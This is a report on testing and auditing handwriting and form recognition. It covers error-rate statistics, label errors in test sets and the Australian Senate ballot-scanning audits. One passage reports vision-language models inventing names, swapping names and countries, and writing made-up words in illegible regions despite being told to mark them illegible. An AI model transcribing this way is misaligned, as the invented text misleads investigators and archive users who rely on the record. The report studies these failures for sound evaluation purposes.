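| Misreads before any rejection | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy on all fields | 98% | 96% |
| Fields rejected | 500 | 1,500 |
| Straight-through rate | 95% | 85% |
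| Unflagged misreads | 120 | 17 |
| Error rate among accepted fields | 1.26% | 0.20% |

System A makes half as many misreads as System B but leaves seven times as many in the data, because its confidence scores flag only 80 of its 200 misreads, while System B's flag 383 of 400. If keying a field costs $0.10, a wrong value costs $20 and keyers get 0.3% of fields wrong, the keying and the remaining errors together cost $2,480 with System A and $580 with System B.

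The buyer could also raise System A's threshold until it rejects 1,500 fields. If that left 60 unflagged misreads, System B would still be better, but if it left 10, System A would be better. The test should therefore compare the products at the same straight-through rate as well as at the suppliers' settings.

Each type of field needs its own result. Suppose the test contains 9,000 tick boxes and 1,000 amounts of money. If System B accepts 800 of the amounts and all 17 unflagged misreads are among them, the error rate for accepted amounts is 2.1%, ten times the average in the table.

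### How many fields to check

Suppose an office checks n accepted fields and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, the office solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The office can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 3/n, which is 0.1% if it finds no errors in 3,000 fields and 1% if it finds none in 300. Only accepted fields count toward n, so if the system accepts 80% of fields, the office has to key about 3,750 to check 3,000 accepted ones.

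This is a hard test even for a good system. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 fields without an error. The office can allow a few errors if it checks more fields:

| Errors found | Error rate if the sample has 3,000 fields | True rate is at most (95% confidence) | Fields needed to support a claim of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
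| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 4,750 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% | 11,900 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The office should choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before the test begins. If it keeps adding fields until the result looks good, it will pass too many bad systems.

An interval shows how low the true rate could be as well as how high. The usual approximation for an observed error rate e is

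e ± 2 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) uses this formula for tests on the 10,000 MNIST digits, where 100 errors give a rate of 1% ± 0.2%. The formula is unreliable when errors are few. For one error in 3,000 fields, it gives 0.03% ± 0.07%, which includes negative error rates. An exact calculation for ten errors in 3,000 fields gives an interval of about 0.16% to 0.61%. The upper end exceeds the 0.57% in the table because the interval splits the 5% risk between its two ends.

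All these figures assume independent errors, but errors tend to cluster on the same forms. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of fields per form and r is the correlation between errors on the same form. With ten fields per form and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 fields provide about as much evidence as 1,580 independent ones, so a sample with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is below about 0.19%. The office can avoid most of this loss of evidence by taking one field from each of 3,000 forms.

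The number of writers matters for the same reason. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) recommend at least 10,000 independent characters when the expected error rate is about 1%, for example 100 characters from each of 100 writers. The true error rate is then, with 95% confidence, at most 1.25 times the best recogniser's test error rate. Yadav and Bottou found that only 48 census employees wrote nearly half of the MNIST test digits. Their digits are very clean and account for few of the errors, so the benchmark's error rate depends mostly on the rest, which high-school students wrote.

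Comparing two systems takes fewer fields than measuring either one, provided that both read the same fields. Yadav and Bottou ignore every digit that both systems get right or both get wrong. If only the first system misreads a digits and only the second misreads b, they conclude with 95% confidence that the first is worse when

a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b)

In one example, one system makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The confidence intervals for their error rates, calculated separately, are about 1.7% to 2.3% and 1.4% to 2.0%, so they overlap. But the first system alone misreads 40 digits, and the second alone misreads 10. The difference of 30 is well above the 12 required to conclude that one system is better, so the second system is better.

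### What the character error rate hides

Suppliers and researchers often report a character error rate, in which a wrong digit in an amount counts the same as a wrong letter in a comment. A recogniser with a lower rate can therefore misread more of the numbers. For example, a batch might contain 1,000 forms, each with a nine-digit identity number, a five-digit amount and a comment of 186 characters. One recogniser gets 1,000 characters wrong, a rate of 0.5%, but all the errors are in the comments, so every number is correct. Another gets 400 characters wrong, a rate of 0.2%, but each error is in a different identity number or amount, so 400 of the 2,000 numbers are wrong.

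The character error rate can make the same work look much better than the field error rate does. The census keyers in NIST's 1994 test got 8.5% of the answers wrong, but only about 1.6% of the characters.

A recogniser with a low character error rate (CER) can still produce invented text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on documents from Uruguay's Berrutti archive, which holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Such archives help investigators identify victims. Uruguay's national human rights institution allowed the release of 175 page images for research. Most of the text is typewritten, sometimes with handwritten notes, and the scans are often badly degraded.

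The researchers ran four conventional recognisers and 13 vision-language models (VLMs), one of them in two modes. They used only software that runs locally, because of the archive's sensitive content. Where a model accepted free instructions, they told it to keep the original spelling, invent nothing and write "[ilegible]" for text it could not read. These are some of the character error rates, in per cent:

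| Recogniser | Type | Median page | Mean of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72 | 11.17 |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 2.01 | 9.19 |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 4.00 | 8.87 |
| docTR | Conventional | 5.74 | 10.23 |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.86 | 20.92 |

Gardella and colleagues write that VLMs consistently had lower error rates than conventional software. That is broadly true of the medians, but docTR had a lower mean than nine of the 14 VLM configurations. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a median error rate of 1.72%, but its mean was so much higher that its error rate on the worse half of the pages must have averaged above 20%.

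Some of these failures are easy to spot. Models skipped large parts of a page, or reached a row of dots and then repeated themselves endlessly. Other failures barely affect the character error rate. An invented name of 15 characters on a page of 2,000 adds only 0.75 percentage points to that page's rate. Models added names to lists of people, even where the text was clear. They also replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, usually where the text was perfectly legible. In a region with no readable text, most models wrote plausible words despite the instruction to mark it as illegible, and the words differed between models.

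The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often a model invents a name or which model does so least. The results for typewritten text also may not apply to handwriting, although invented text also appeared in the Baidu benchmark's handwritten documents. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and identifiers in the reference text and scoring them separately. A form-reading test that reports a result for each field type already separates these scores.

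### Errors in the reference answers

A test can also count a correct reading as an error if the reference answer, or label, is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, including MNIST. Their software compared each label with the probabilities from a network that had not trained on that image, and flagged 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Five online workers then reviewed each one, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

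The human check found 15 wrong labels, or 0.15% of all the images. For ten of these, most workers chose the digit the software had suggested over the original label. For the other five, either most workers rejected both digits or there was no majority. The true number of wrong labels could be higher, because nobody checked the 9,900 images the software had not flagged.

A 0.15% error rate in the test labels hardly matters when a system is 95% accurate, but it matters a great deal when the reported accuracy is 99.8%. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, 99.8% means 20 disagreements with the labels. If the system correctly read the ten digits with a clear alternative label, only ten of the 20 are real misreads and its true accuracy is 99.9%. If it repeated all ten wrong labels, it made 30 misreads and its accuracy is 99.7%. Chance adds about as much uncertainty, since 20 errors are compatible with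 a true error rate from 0.12% to 0.31%. The network with a reported accuracy of 99.87% disagreed with only 13 labels, so it must have agreed with at least two of the 15 disputed ones.

Wrong labels can also affect measurements of how well people read. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) reports an error rate of 2.37% for people reading single handwritten digits, excluding four mislabelled images. An earlier study reported 2.5%, apparently because it included those images.

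An office's own reference answers contain mistakes too. If double entry leaves 0.14% of fields wrong, as in the pooled medical studies, a sample of 3,000 fields has about four wrong reference answers. A perfect recogniser would appear to make about four errors, and the test could support only a claimed error rate of about 0.3%. A person should therefore check every disagreement against the original form, without knowing which answer came from the machine. This removes the false errors but doesn't catch misreadings that the machine and both keyers share.

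Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, developed a similar check for whole lines of handwriting. They train a line recogniser on a dataset and stop once its error rate on separate validation lines no longer improves, because networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. They then compare the recogniser's reading of each line with its label. If the character error rate is above 25%, a person inspects the line and decides whether the label is wrong or the handwriting is hard to read.

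The researchers found errors in five of six datasets, which cover Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Pashto and two West African languages. These are the results for the test sets of four:

| Dataset | Flawed test lines | Character error rate on all test lines | Character error rate without the flawed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muharaf (historical Arabic) | 126 of 1,334 (9.4%) | 10.11% | 8.47% |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde) | 86 (9.2%) | 10.59% | 9.42% |
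| PHTI (Pashto) | 72 of 5,400 (1.3%) | 8.22% | 7.42% |
| NUST-UHWR (Urdu) | 5 of 1,061 (0.5%) | 6.70% | 6.42% |

The recognisers had the same training in both columns, so the improvement comes entirely from changes to the test, though not all of it comes from correcting wrong answers. Only nine of the 126 flawed Muharaf lines had a wrong transcription. Most of the others contained another script, a stamp or a signature, or were badly cut out of the page. Al-azzawi and colleagues removed all these lines instead of correcting them. Removing them is reasonable for comparing recognisers of Arabic handwriting, but an office whose forms have stamps and crooked lines needs to know what its system does with them.

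The method also misses some errors. In the Ajami test set, 29 of the 86 flawed lines had a character error rate below the 25% limit. This limit, like the one in Jha's system, is too loose for numbers, because a nine-digit number with one wrong digit would still pass.

### Checking accepted fields during use

The results of an acceptance test apply to the system, forms and writers at the time of the test, and all three can change. Many offices have staff who see the machine's mistakes every day as they key or review rejected fields, but these staff never see an unflagged misread, because it is in a field the machine accepted.

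Their results can even look better when the system gets worse. Suppose a supplier's update raises the confidence scores without making the readings any more accurate:

| Per 10,000 fields | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All misreads | 418 | 428 |
| Rejected fields | 1,000 | 500 |
| Misreads among rejected fields | 400 | 200 |
| Unflagged misreads | 18 | 228 |
| Error rate among accepted fields | 0.2% | 2.4% |

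Unflagged misreads have risen more than twelvefold. But the people who handle rejected fields still find that 40% of the readings are wrong, and they have half as much work, so a manager could reasonably think the system has improved.

To detect the change, the office has to check a random sample of accepted fields, including those with the highest scores. Blind keying is better than review because reviewers are most likely to miss errors when errors are rare. By checking 100 fields a day, the office would find about one error a week before the update and two or three a day after it. At six seconds per field, the keying takes ten minutes a day. A few of the checks should use the paper instead of the image, to catch scanner errors.

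Small changes take longer to find. Suppose the office checks 3,000 accepted fields a month and expects six errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it will get a false alarm about one month in 23. But if the true error rate doubles to 0.4%, the office has only a 65% chance of detecting the change in the first month.

*Testing Production Data Capture Quality* describes an independent system that monitored data capture in the 2010 US census. It sampled the finished output, produced reference answers with partly automated methods and scored the results in near-real time. From March to September 2010, it checked 865,000 forms of more than 50 types, about one in 190 of the more than 164 million paper questionnaires the Census Bureau processed that year. The monitoring aimed to find clusters of errors that an overall average would hide. It also confirmed that the contractor's system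 met its accuracy requirements.

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. The Census Bureau's quality standards list responses such as repairing unacceptable batches, retraining keyers, and adjusting and retesting automated systems. The documentation for CSPro, a software package for censuses and surveys, advises finding scanning errors early, before a systematic fault spreads through the data.

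The checked records can also help later users of the data. *Data-Entry and Verification in the Minnesota Sample* describes a project that keyed historical US census records and verified the information on a tenth of the people. The verification gave an error rate for each variable, and researchers who didn't need the full dataset could use only the verified records.

### New forms and new models

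A new version of a form can change the accuracy even if the questions stay the same, as probably happened with the phone number forms in Bihar. The regular sample may not reveal this for a long time. If 1% of forms use the new version, a monthly check of 3,000 fields includes only about 30 from it, and even if all 30 were read correctly, the error rate could still be as high as 10%. So the new version needs its own acceptance test, or at least a much larger share of the checks in its first weeks.

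An update from the supplier also calls for a new test. Wilson and colleagues warn that replacing one component with another that scores better on its own can lower a system's overall performance. For example, a new recogniser may be more accurate on well-separated digits but worse on the fragments that the existing software produces when it cuts a number in the wrong place. The old confidence threshold may not suit the new scores, so the office has to remeasure the error rate among accepted fields. With an online service, the model can change without the customer installing anything. The contract should require notice of changes and, if possible, access to the old version until the office has tested the new one.

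The office can keep a labelled set of forms and run both versions on it. Yadav and Bottou provide some evidence on how reliable such a set remains after repeated use. The creators of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, which researchers then used for 25 years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and tested several types of recogniser on them. A version of LeNet-5 misread 0.82% of the distributed digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. Chance may explain part of that difference, but other recognisers also tended to do slightly worse on the reconstructed digits, though their ranking stayed broadly the same. An old test set is therefore reasonable for choosing between two versions of a model, but an office that wants to know the current error rate needs a fresh sample.

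## Auditing a sample of the finished data: the Australian Senate count

Australia's Parliament made this audit compulsory in 2021, and the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) has carried it out at both federal elections since. While staff turn Senate ballots into data, auditors pick a sample of more than 10,000 papers and compare each one with its electronic record.

### From ballot paper to electronic vote

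Senate voters number their choices in order. They can number parties in the boxes above a line across the ballot, or individual candidates in the boxes below it. Voters are instructed to number at least six boxes above the line or 12 below it.

Each state elects several senators at once by the single transferable vote. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is just over a seventh of the votes in a contest for six seats. Votes beyond the quota pass to the voters' next choices at a reduced weight. If nobody has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and that candidate's ballots also pass to the voters' next choices. A computer does the counting because staff would otherwise have to sort millions of papers through hundreds of rounds.

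The effect of a misread depends on where it occurs. A vote below the line is valid, or "formal", only if each number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once. A vote above the line needs only a single 1. If a later number is missing or appears twice, the computer uses the preferences before it and ignores the rest.

Until 2016, fewer than 3% of ballots had votes below the line, and staff had to enter preferences only for those. After the voting rules changed that year, they had to enter preferences from every ballot, about 15.5 million in 2022. The AEC therefore had its contractor, Fujifilm, scan the papers in each state and territory capital. Software reads the numbers from a pure black-and-white image.

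The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) gives differing accounts of the next step. Its *Central Senate Scrutiny* (2024) describes an operator who examines ballots with unusual or unreadable marks, while its answers to common questions describe one operator who looks at every ballot and two who look at informal or unusual ones. In either case, a second operator also keys every ballot blind, and AEC staff resolve any differences.

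Candidates can send observers, called scrutineers, to watch this work and challenge decisions. A scrutineer who disputes a number can ask for the original paper, and the AEC can refuse only if the delay would threaten the election timetable. The senior electoral officer for the state has the final say.

### Why Parliament required an audit

After each election, the AEC publishes the preferences from every formal ballot, so anyone can write a program to repeat the count. The cryptographer Vanessa Teague and her colleague Andrew Conway did this and found mistakes in past counts, mainly in the rules for breaking ties, though none had changed a result. But nobody outside the AEC could check whether the published preferences matched the paper ballots. Scrutineers could watch operators at their screens, but they couldn't see whether the scanner had produced an accurate image or whether the software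 had stored what the screen showed.

There was little evidence on the error rate. After the 2016 election, the national audit office described a check in which officials had found four errors in 1,510 ballots. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, point out that the officials had compared only the first six preferences. Teague, a co-author, wrote that repeated requests for the error rate had produced only vague estimates and raw data.

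The *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Assurance of Senate Counting) Act 2021* added section 273AC to Australia's electoral law. The section requires the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) to check "statistically significant samples" of ballots throughout the count, with at least 5,000 ballots checked at a general election. The AEC must publish its method before polling day and the outcome within 14 days of the formal end of the election. The section doesn't define "statistically significant", set a maximum error rate or specify what should happen if the rate is too high.

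### How the auditors choose and check ballots

Auditors first check whether the scanned image matches the paper, and then whether the stored preferences match the paper. The first check is essential because the operators who key the ballots normally work from the image, so they can't correct a scanner's mistakes. A mismatch in either check is called an exception.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics advised the AEC to check one in 3,000 ballots in New South Wales and Victoria, but one in 120 in the Northern Territory. Each state and territory is a separate contest, so each needs a useful sample of its own. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of ballots in the sample and hardly at all on the number in the state, so smaller contests need higher sampling rates.

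For 2025, the AEC wanted to be at least 99% sure that a state with a true exception rate of 0.45% would show less than 1% in its sample. (Its published method gives 99.5%.) The planned sample for Victoria was 1,400 ballots. At a true rate of 0.45%, that sample would contain about six exceptions on average, and the chance of 14 or more, which is 1% of the sample, is about 0.5%. The sample can also reveal a much worse system, because a state with a true rate of 1.5% would show less than 1% only about one time in 23. But a sample of this size can't distinguish a rate of 0.45% from one of 0.6%.

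According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Methodology for the Ballot Paper Assurance Sampling Process for the 2025 Federal Election*, the auditors pick sealed containers of ballots that have just been scanned. They take three batches of 50 ballots from each container, then five ballots from each batch. The scanning staff don't know which containers the auditors will choose until scanning is over, so they can't take extra care with them.

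Picking ballots in clusters saves a lot of carrying, but one scanner fault or careless operator may affect several ballots in the same batch. The published error margins for the states match a standard formula that treats every ballot as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow.

The two audits defined an exception differently. In 2022, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) hired temporary workers, and the audit firm Axiom Associates trained them. They worked in pairs using a method that the AEC's *Methodology for the Ballot Paper Sampling Process for Senate Election 2022* (2022) calls "call and confirm". If this meant reading aloud to a partner, it may have caught fewer errors than retyping the data, as it did in the student experiments. Other workers repeated 30% of the second-stage checks.

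Three experienced AEC officers then read each suspect ballot without seeing the stored data. The auditors recorded a second-stage exception only if all three disagreed with the stored version. In 2025, the accounting firm EY did the audit and made the final decisions itself, after asking the AEC for comments on each suspect ballot.

### What the audits found

EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025) gives these results for each state and territory:

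| State or territory | Ballots cast | Ballots checked | Exceptions | Exception rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 5,219,341 | 1,781 | 11 | 0.62% (0.35 to 1.10) |
| Victoria | 4,232,062 | 1,579 | 8 | 0.51% (0.26 to 1.00) |
| Queensland | 3,326,040 | 1,532 | 1 | 0.07% (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Western Australia | 1,665,347 | 1,533 | 8 | 0.52% (0.27 to 1.03) |
| South Australia | 1,202,114 | 1,353 | 6 | 0.44% (0.21 to 0.96) |
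| Tasmania | 384,460 | 1,242 | 6 | 0.48% (0.23 to 1.05) |
| Australian Capital Territory | 298,737 | 1,202 | 1 | 0.08% (0.02 to 0.46) |
| Northern Territory | 110,393 | 1,186 | 3 | 0.25% (0.09 to 0.74) |

The sample had 44 exceptions in 11,408 ballots, so 99.61% of the sampled ballots matched. To estimate the national rate, EY weighted each state's exception rate by its share of the national vote, because a ballot in the Northern Territory was about 30 times as likely to be sampled as one in New South Wales. New South Wales and Victoria had above-average exception rates, and they had 58% of all ballots but only 29% of the sample. The weighted exception rate is 0.44%, which is a match rate of 99.56%, with a 95% interval from 99.42% to 99.67%. The AEC's official statement gives the top of this interval, 99.67%, rather than the estimate.

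The 2022 result was almost the same. Axiom Associates' *External statistical assurance of the Senate ballot papers* (2022), a draft that the AEC released after a freedom of information request from Teague, reports 40 exceptions in 10,103 ballots. After a similar weighting, 99.55% of ballots matched, plus or minus 0.129 percentage points.

An exception rate of 0.44% is equivalent to about 72,000 ballots nationally in 2025, but not all exceptions affected the count. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* attributes seven of the 44 exceptions to scanning. Four of these ballots were too damaged to scan, and staff had correctly captured their preferences another way. For the other three, all in Victoria, the auditors found no image of the ballot in the records for its batch.

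The other 37 exceptions concerned the reading of handwritten numbers and marks. The voter's list of preferences ended too early in the data in 16 cases and too late in six. Four valid votes were left out of the count, one invalid vote was included, and one ballot was counted above the line instead of below. The remaining nine exceptions did not affect the preferences used.

Without the 13 harmless cases, 31 exceptions remain. Weighted by state, they amount to about 0.33% of ballots, or one in 300.

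The two audits' totals are also not directly comparable, because Axiom left out ballots whose data contained a wrong mark that had no effect on the vote, while EY counted nine of them. If EY had left them out too, it would have had 28 second-stage exceptions in 11,408 ballots, compared with Axiom's 33 in 10,103. EY's rate would then be lower, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance rather than improvement.

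### Misreads that survived human checking

The AEC attributes most of the 2025 exceptions to voters who did not follow the instructions or wrote unclear numbers. A separate list from Axiom Associates describes every second-stage exception from 2022, and many of them look like ordinary misreads. In 14 of the 33, the data had the wrong number in a box. In eight, a number was missing from the data. Another had two numbers in each other's place, and the remaining ten involved ticks, crosses, deletions or unusual marks. These are some of the wrong numbers:

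| On the paper | In the data | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | The vote stopped after two preferences instead of six |
| 17 | 27 | The vote stopped after 16 preferences instead of 39 |
| 11 | 1 | A second 1 made the whole vote invalid |
| 9 | 4 | A second 4 made the whole vote, below the line, invalid |
| 7 | 1 | An invalid vote entered the count |

Most of these errors left a visible gap or repetition in the sequence of preferences. The sequence therefore works somewhat like a check digit, though a weaker one, because voters also skip and repeat numbers. The AEC sends marked ballots that look invalid to an additional operator. If it also did so in 2022, this check failed to recover the nine valid votes that Axiom found missing from the count.

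On the South Australian ballot with the swapped numbers, the voter put a 3 in column B and a 2 in column C. The stored vote had them the other way round, and one of the data entries also had the 3 in column C. Neither version breaks the sequence, so no rule could have caught the error.

The scanning faults of 2022 were rarer, but keying would not have exposed them. On one ballot in the Northern Territory, a light smudge lay over a number that was still readable on paper. The scanner darkened the smudge so much that the number was unreadable in the image, and the preference was missing from the data. In New South Wales, two ballots had no image, and two others in the same batch appeared twice. One Victorian batch had 51 papers but only 50 images. The AEC says that staff compare the number of scanned papers with the number in the batch, so either this check or someone's count must have been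 wrong.

### An error rate for people and software together

The audits measure the errors that remain after the recogniser, operators and adjudicators have finished, so the 99.56% reflects the accuracy of the whole process, not of the recogniser alone. If a typical ballot had six digits and each exception were one wrong digit, an exception rate of 0.44% would mean an error rate of 0.07% per digit. That is about half the error rate of the best networks on MNIST, so human checking is a more likely explanation for the low rate than an exceptionally good recogniser.

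The audit reports don't give an error rate for the recogniser alone. If it misread 0.5% of digits, about 3% of six-digit ballots would have at least one error before human checking, which is nearly 490,000 of the 16.4 million ballots in 2025.

People also cause some of the remaining errors. Axiom found that second-stage exceptions often arose because Fujifilm or AEC staff had inconsistently applied the rules on unclear votes, such as those with ticks and crosses. A better recogniser would not correct these errors. Axiom suggested that the AEC look at its controls on data entry and review.

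### Could the errors have changed a result?

In July 2025, the AEC asked the Australian Bureau of Statistics whether exceptions could have changed who won a seat in New South Wales, Victoria or Western Australia, where the margins were small compared with the exception rates. The Bureau's *Senate Election 2025* (2025) compares the last candidate to win a seat with the first to miss out. It uses a hypothetical correction in which the votes on all the wrong ballots go back to the right candidates. If the errors have no systematic pattern, most of the corrections cancel out, and the question is how far chance could move the gap between the two candidates.

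The bureau calculates

z = d(1 − r) / √(4Nr / (K − 1))

where d is the gap between the two candidates, r is the exception rate, N is their combined number of votes and K is the number of candidates. The result, z, shows how many times larger the gap is than the typical change from random errors.

In New South Wales, the gap was 17,326 votes, and the two candidates had 1,252,638 votes between them. The bureau used an exception rate of 1.1%, the top of the state's interval. The calculation has three steps:

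1. The adjusted gap is 17,326 × (1 − 0.011), or 17,135.
2. With two candidates, K − 1 is 1, so the typical change is √(4 × 1,252,638 × 0.011), or about 235 votes.
3. Dividing 17,135 by 235 gives a z of about 73.

The bureau's own result is 72.99, although the denominator printed in its example doesn't produce that figure and appears to be a misprint.

An exception rate of 1.1% means about 13,800 wrong ballots among those of the two candidates. Correcting one moves a vote from one candidate to the other, which changes the gap between them by two votes. The formula is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide the direction of each correction. The changes therefore largely cancel out, and the typical net effect is 2 × √13,800, or 235 votes. The bureau puts the chance of a change of more than 500 votes at 1.76% and of more than 1,000 at 0.00126%. It calls the chance of a change of more than 17,135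 "incalculably small". The z-scores for Victoria and Western Australia were about 160 and 64.

These results depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors fall randomly. To reverse the result in New South Wales, about 81% of the 13,800 wrong ballots would have to favour the winner. At the estimated exception rate of 0.62%, only about 7,700 ballots would be wrong, and correcting them could not close the gap even if every one had favoured the winner.

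That is reassuring, but the calculation covers only ballots that reached one of the last two candidates. If a misread ends a voter's list too early, the ballot may drop out of the count before reaching either of them. At the estimated error rate, about 32,000 ballots across the state were recorded wrongly, nearly twice the gap. Nobody knows how many of these should have gone to the losing candidate.

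The bureau bases its assumption on the audit, which found no sign of bias. But the audit found only 11 exceptions in New South Wales, two of them harmless, so it could have detected a bias only if it was extreme.

### Random errors can favour some candidates

Blom and colleagues question this assumption. Even if the system misreads every digit with the same probability, the errors can hurt some candidates more than others, because different candidates' supporters fill in the ballot differently.

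If the system misreads one digit in 1,000, 0.1% of votes above the line become invalid because it misreads their 1, and about 0.6% of votes below the line become invalid because it misreads one of the numbers from 1 to 6. (Both figures leave out misreads that turn another number into one of these.) A candidate who depends on votes below the line therefore loses about six times as large a share of them as a candidate who depends on votes above the line. These losses always go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

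A longer list of preferences also gives the system more chances to misread a digit and end the vote early. A voter who numbered all 82 candidates in Victoria in 2019 wrote 155 digits. If the system misread one digit in 1,000, about 14% of such ballots would have at least one error. Blom et al. asked 15 colleagues who voted below the line in that election to find their own ballots in the published data. Twelve ballots were exactly right, and three had one preference that differed from the voter's own record. The sample is very small, and the voters may have made some of these mistakes themselves, but the result is consistent with long lists being more vulnerable.

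The audits support part of this argument. In 2025, 20 exceptions cut a vote short or removed it, while seven added preferences or an invalid vote. In 2022, the numbers were 24 and eight. In both years, errors shortened or removed votes about three times as often as they added preferences or votes, but the bureau's formula treats each error as moving a vote from one candidate to another.

In the New South Wales example, the last two candidates averaged about 626,000 votes each. Suppose all of one candidate's votes came from below the line and all of the other's from above it, and that the system misread one digit in 1,000. The first candidate would lose about 3,800 votes and the second about 600. The difference of about 3,100 votes is far more than the 235 that random cancellation would produce, but less than a fifth of the actual gap. Two real candidates are unlikely to differ this much in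 how their votes were cast.

Blom and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they added simulated errors to real votes from 2016 and 2019. In almost all the elections they tested, no plausible error rate changed who won, and the few exceptions were obviously very close contests. They didn't test deliberate tampering, which could change a result with far fewer wrong votes.

### Comparing the error rate with the margin

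*Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, which doesn't assume that errors cancel out. An auditor estimates the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter who wins a seat, and compares this margin with the interval for the error rate. If the whole interval is below the margin, the audit can end. If the margin is inside the interval, the auditor should check more ballots. If the whole interval is above the margin, someone has to investigate what the errors are and where they came from, and may have to re-examine all the papers.

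The table applies this test to the closest contests. The 2022 margins come from the researchers' computer search. The 2025 margins are half the gap between the last two candidates, assuming every ballot counts at full weight.

| Contest | Votes that would have to change | Share of ballots | 95% interval for the exception rate | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria 2022 | 9,341 | 0.24% | 0.22% to 1.06% | Check more ballots |
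| Western Australia 2022 | 11,745 | 0.77% | 0.00% to 0.60% | End the audit |
| South Australia 2022 | 9,306 | 0.82% | 0.09% to 0.85% | Check more ballots |
| New South Wales 2025 | 8,663 | 0.17% | 0.35% to 1.10% | Investigate |
| Victoria 2025 | 16,021 | 0.38% | 0.26% to 1.00% | Check more ballots |
| Western Australia 2025 | 4,199 | 0.25% | 0.27% to 1.03% | Investigate |

The bureau's method gives a very different answer for the same contests. In Victoria in 2022, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 42,000 wrong ballots. If the errors were random, they would typically shift the gap by about 410 votes, but overturning the result would take a shift of nearly 19,000. By the researchers' test, even the estimated 25,000 wrong ballots are too many, because they exceed the 9,341 votes that would have to change to overturn the result.

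The researchers' test is too strict for judging who won, since it treats every error as if it had favoured the winner. Some of the exceptions in 2025 had no effect. The bureau's method is too lenient, because it makes no allowance for bias and covers only the last two candidates. A small change earlier in the count can alter the order in which candidates drop out, and therefore the result. Blom and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate the exact margin in a typical Senate contest, so their own margins may also be too large.

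The known sources of bias seem too weak to have changed any of these results, but that conclusion rests on simulations and assumptions about the errors, not directly on the audit. Some past contests have had margins of a few hundred votes, and in a contest that close, this sample could not show whether errors had changed the result.

### What observers can verify

Before the law passed, Teague supported the audit but wanted three additions, none of which Parliament included. Scrutineers would receive the stored preferences before the audit started. The auditors would choose ballots in a way that others could repeat, for instance by feeding dice rolls into a published program. The law would also say what to do if the audit found a high error rate, as in the United States, where officials usually check a larger sample.

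Scrutineers can watch the audit, but the AEC doesn't let them raise challenges as they can during the count. They also have to trust that the auditor chose the containers at random. In 2022, the auditors didn't record an exception if even one AEC officer agreed with the stored data. This was meant to apply the rules on unclear votes as experienced staff would, but it probably made the error rate look lower, because ballots on which the officers disagreed with each other were never counted as errors.

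Both audits also relied on the AEC's own system to look up the stored preferences. Blom and colleagues argue that an audit should not reuse any hardware or software from the original process, because a fault there could affect the audit in the same way.

The audits start from ballot papers, so they can't find an electronic vote that has no matching paper. Axiom acknowledges this and leaves the risk to the separate security assessment that the 2021 law also requires. The hand count of first preferences at polling places, which scrutineers watch, would expose a large number of false votes, but it doesn't protect later preferences.

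The AEC has answered some of the criticism in practice. In *Audit methodology for the Senate digitisation process* (June 2022), Teague complained that the AEC had not published the bureau's sampling advice before polling day. For the 2025 election, the AEC published the sampling rates and selection method in November 2024. Its samples have been more than twice the legal minimum, and it points out that outside auditors did the work and scrutineers could watch both the count and the audit.

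The 2021 law also requires the AEC to publish every formal ballot's preferences, with its batch and paper number, within seven days of the formal end of the election. Scrutineers who copy down ballots during the audit can later check them against the published data. But they get the data only after the auditors have chosen the sample, so someone could have corrected the data for the sampled ballots and left the rest wrong. Teague's proposal to give scrutineers the data before the sample is chosen would remove that possibility.

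## Which human checks institutions keep, and why

Australian law requires officials to audit the Senate count, but few other institutions that read handwriting have such a specific duty. Some keep people because their software can't yet handle the volume, and others because an error would cost them money or break a rule.

### Scanning paper tax returns in the United States

For decades, staff at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have typed in the figures from paper income tax returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, reports in *Return Processing* (2024) that more than a dozen people handle each return. They open the envelope, check that nothing is left inside, sort and number the return, mark it up for data entry, type in the figures and deal with any errors.

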